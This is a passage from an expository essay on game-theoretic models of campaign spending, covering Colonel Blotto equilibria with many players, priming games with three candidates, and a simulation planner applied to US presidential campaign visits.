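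The result holds even if every player has only three units, so it doesn't come from the explosion in the number of allocations. The proof builds a logic circuit out of Blotto players. For each variable in the circuit, one player keeps a unit on each of two battlefields and uses the third unit to signal 0 or 1. Other players react to the signal and pass it on, so anyone who found an equilibrium of the game would also have solved the circuit. With one unit each the problem is easy, and with two it is open. (It becomes hard again with one unit and identical values if ties can favour some players, as they might favour an incumbent.)

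For parties with different priorities, this means there is probably no efficient general method for predicting what they will do. It also makes it harder to believe that they would find an equilibrium by reasoning alone. But the proof uses games in which the number of players keeps growing, so it doesn't show that an election with five parties is hard to solve. In that case, I think the more serious problem is that different values can produce several equilibria, as they already can with two parties.

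Under the lottery rule, by contrast, Duffy and Matros showed that adding parties makes the game no harder to solve, as long as all parties value the issues alike. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2022), in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, found a similar equilibrium for battlefields that come up one after another. If seven equal issues dominate the news in turn, each party spends a seventh of its budget on the first, a sixth of the remainder on the second, and so on. This rule holds even if the parties have unequal budgets or one of them gains or loses money along the way.

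### Priming with three or more candidates

The priming game is also easier to solve with many parties than Blotto under the auction rule, at least if the parties care only about their share of the vote. Shaki and colleagues prove that it then always has a pure equilibrium, although some parties may have to divide their budgets among several issues. Their algorithm finds such an equilibrium by trying every combination of issues that the parties might spend on. If there are seven issues and the parties spend their whole budgets, there are about 2 million combinations for three parties and 33 billion for five.

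An equilibrium may not exist if candidates' main aim is to come first and their second is to win as many votes as possible. In one example from Shaki and colleagues, only candidate A has money. If A spends it all on the first issue, A, B and C receive votes in the ratio 10:0:11. If A spends it all on the second, the ratio is 10:9:9. Spending on the first issue takes votes from B, which raises A's share, but it also helps C.

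| A's money on the first issue | Votes for A, B and C | A's share of the vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 : 9 : 9 | 35.7% | A |
| 40% | 10 : 5.4 : 9.8 | 39.7% | A |
| 49% | 10 : 4.59 : 9.98 | 40.7% | A |
| 50% | 10 : 4.5 : 10 | 40.8% | A and C tie |

A wants to get as close to 50 per cent as possible without reaching it. Whatever A chooses, a slightly better choice exists, so A has no best allocation and the game has no equilibrium.

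This problem seems mostly technical to me. If A has 100 indivisible units, its best choice is to put 49 on the first issue. More generally, a game with finitely many players and allocations always has an equilibrium, though perhaps only in mixed strategies.

It is unknown whether an equilibrium always exists when three or more candidates care only about winning. Equilibria that do exist can be strange. Suppose three candidates with equal budgets each own a different issue. If all three campaign on the first candidate's issue, neither loser can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium even though both spend money helping their opponent.

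### A planner for presidential campaigns

In *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto*, Valles and Beaglehole (2024) tried to turn the two-player game into a practical planning tool. Their program simulates two campaigns that play each other thousands of times. After each round, each campaign becomes more likely to use the allocations that would have done well against its rival's past choices. Their average play approaches an equilibrium. The program took 17.6 seconds to find an approximate solution to the game with 20 battlefields and 30 units a side.

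The program accepts any rule for how spending decides a battlefield, as long as the players know it. Valles and Beaglehole compared the auction rule, the lottery rule, and the rule behind Brams and Davis's 3/2 prediction. They then applied Brams and Davis's rule to the candidates' actual visits to nine battleground states in 2008 and eight in 2020.

The program's solution to the Republicans' actual visits was for the Democrats to give up some states in order to secure others. In 2008, the Democrats had 98 visits and the Republicans had 114. The solution concentrated the Democrats' visits on four states, including three of the four with the most electoral votes. In 2020, the Democrats had 45 visits and the Republicans had 61, enough to compete everywhere. The solution that year was for the Democrats to visit five states more often than the Republicans did and almost abandon the other three.

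This advice assumes that the Democrats know where the Republicans will campaign and that the Republicans won't respond. A campaign never learns its opponent's plans in time. Brams and Davis's rule also makes the chance of winning each state unrealistically sensitive to small differences in resources, which increases the benefit of abandoning some states.

When both simulated campaigns adapted, their average allocations were usually close to proportional, even under the rule for which Brams and Davis had predicted the 3/2 pattern. Valles and Beaglehole report that the 3/2 rule does better when states differ greatly in value, but the distances they print for that case suggest the opposite.

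### When the payoff itself is uncertain

Nobody knows which rule applies to policy issues, and using the wrong one in the program can do more harm than an imperfect calculation. In the seven-issue example with budgets of 100 and 60, suppose the poorer party prepares for the auction rule and skips issues at random, but the lottery rule applies and its rival spreads its money evenly. The poorer party then wins 1.9 issues on average instead of 2.6, a loss of 28 per cent. By comparison, Valles and Beaglehole's program typically comes within about 5 per cent of an equilibrium.

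A party that is wrong about priming can put most of its money into the wrong issue. In the earlier example, party A led on health care and trailed on crime. If A believes that advertising can easily change voters' opinions, it should put 53 per cent of its money into crime, according to the exact solution. But if advertising changes no opinions and B spends everything on crime, A wins 51 per cent of the vote with that split, compared with 55 per cent if it had campaigned only on health care.

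A fast program can still help show which advice depends on the unknown rule. The near-proportional averages appeared under all three rules that Valles and Beaglehole tried, so a party unsure which of them applies could use the issues' values to guide its average spending over many campaigns. But it would not know whether to follow those averages in every campaign or vary its spending unpredictably around them. And if its advertisements mainly prime voters, even the averages would be wrong. To settle these questions, the party would have to measure how its advertisements affect voters, which no algorithm for solving the game can do.
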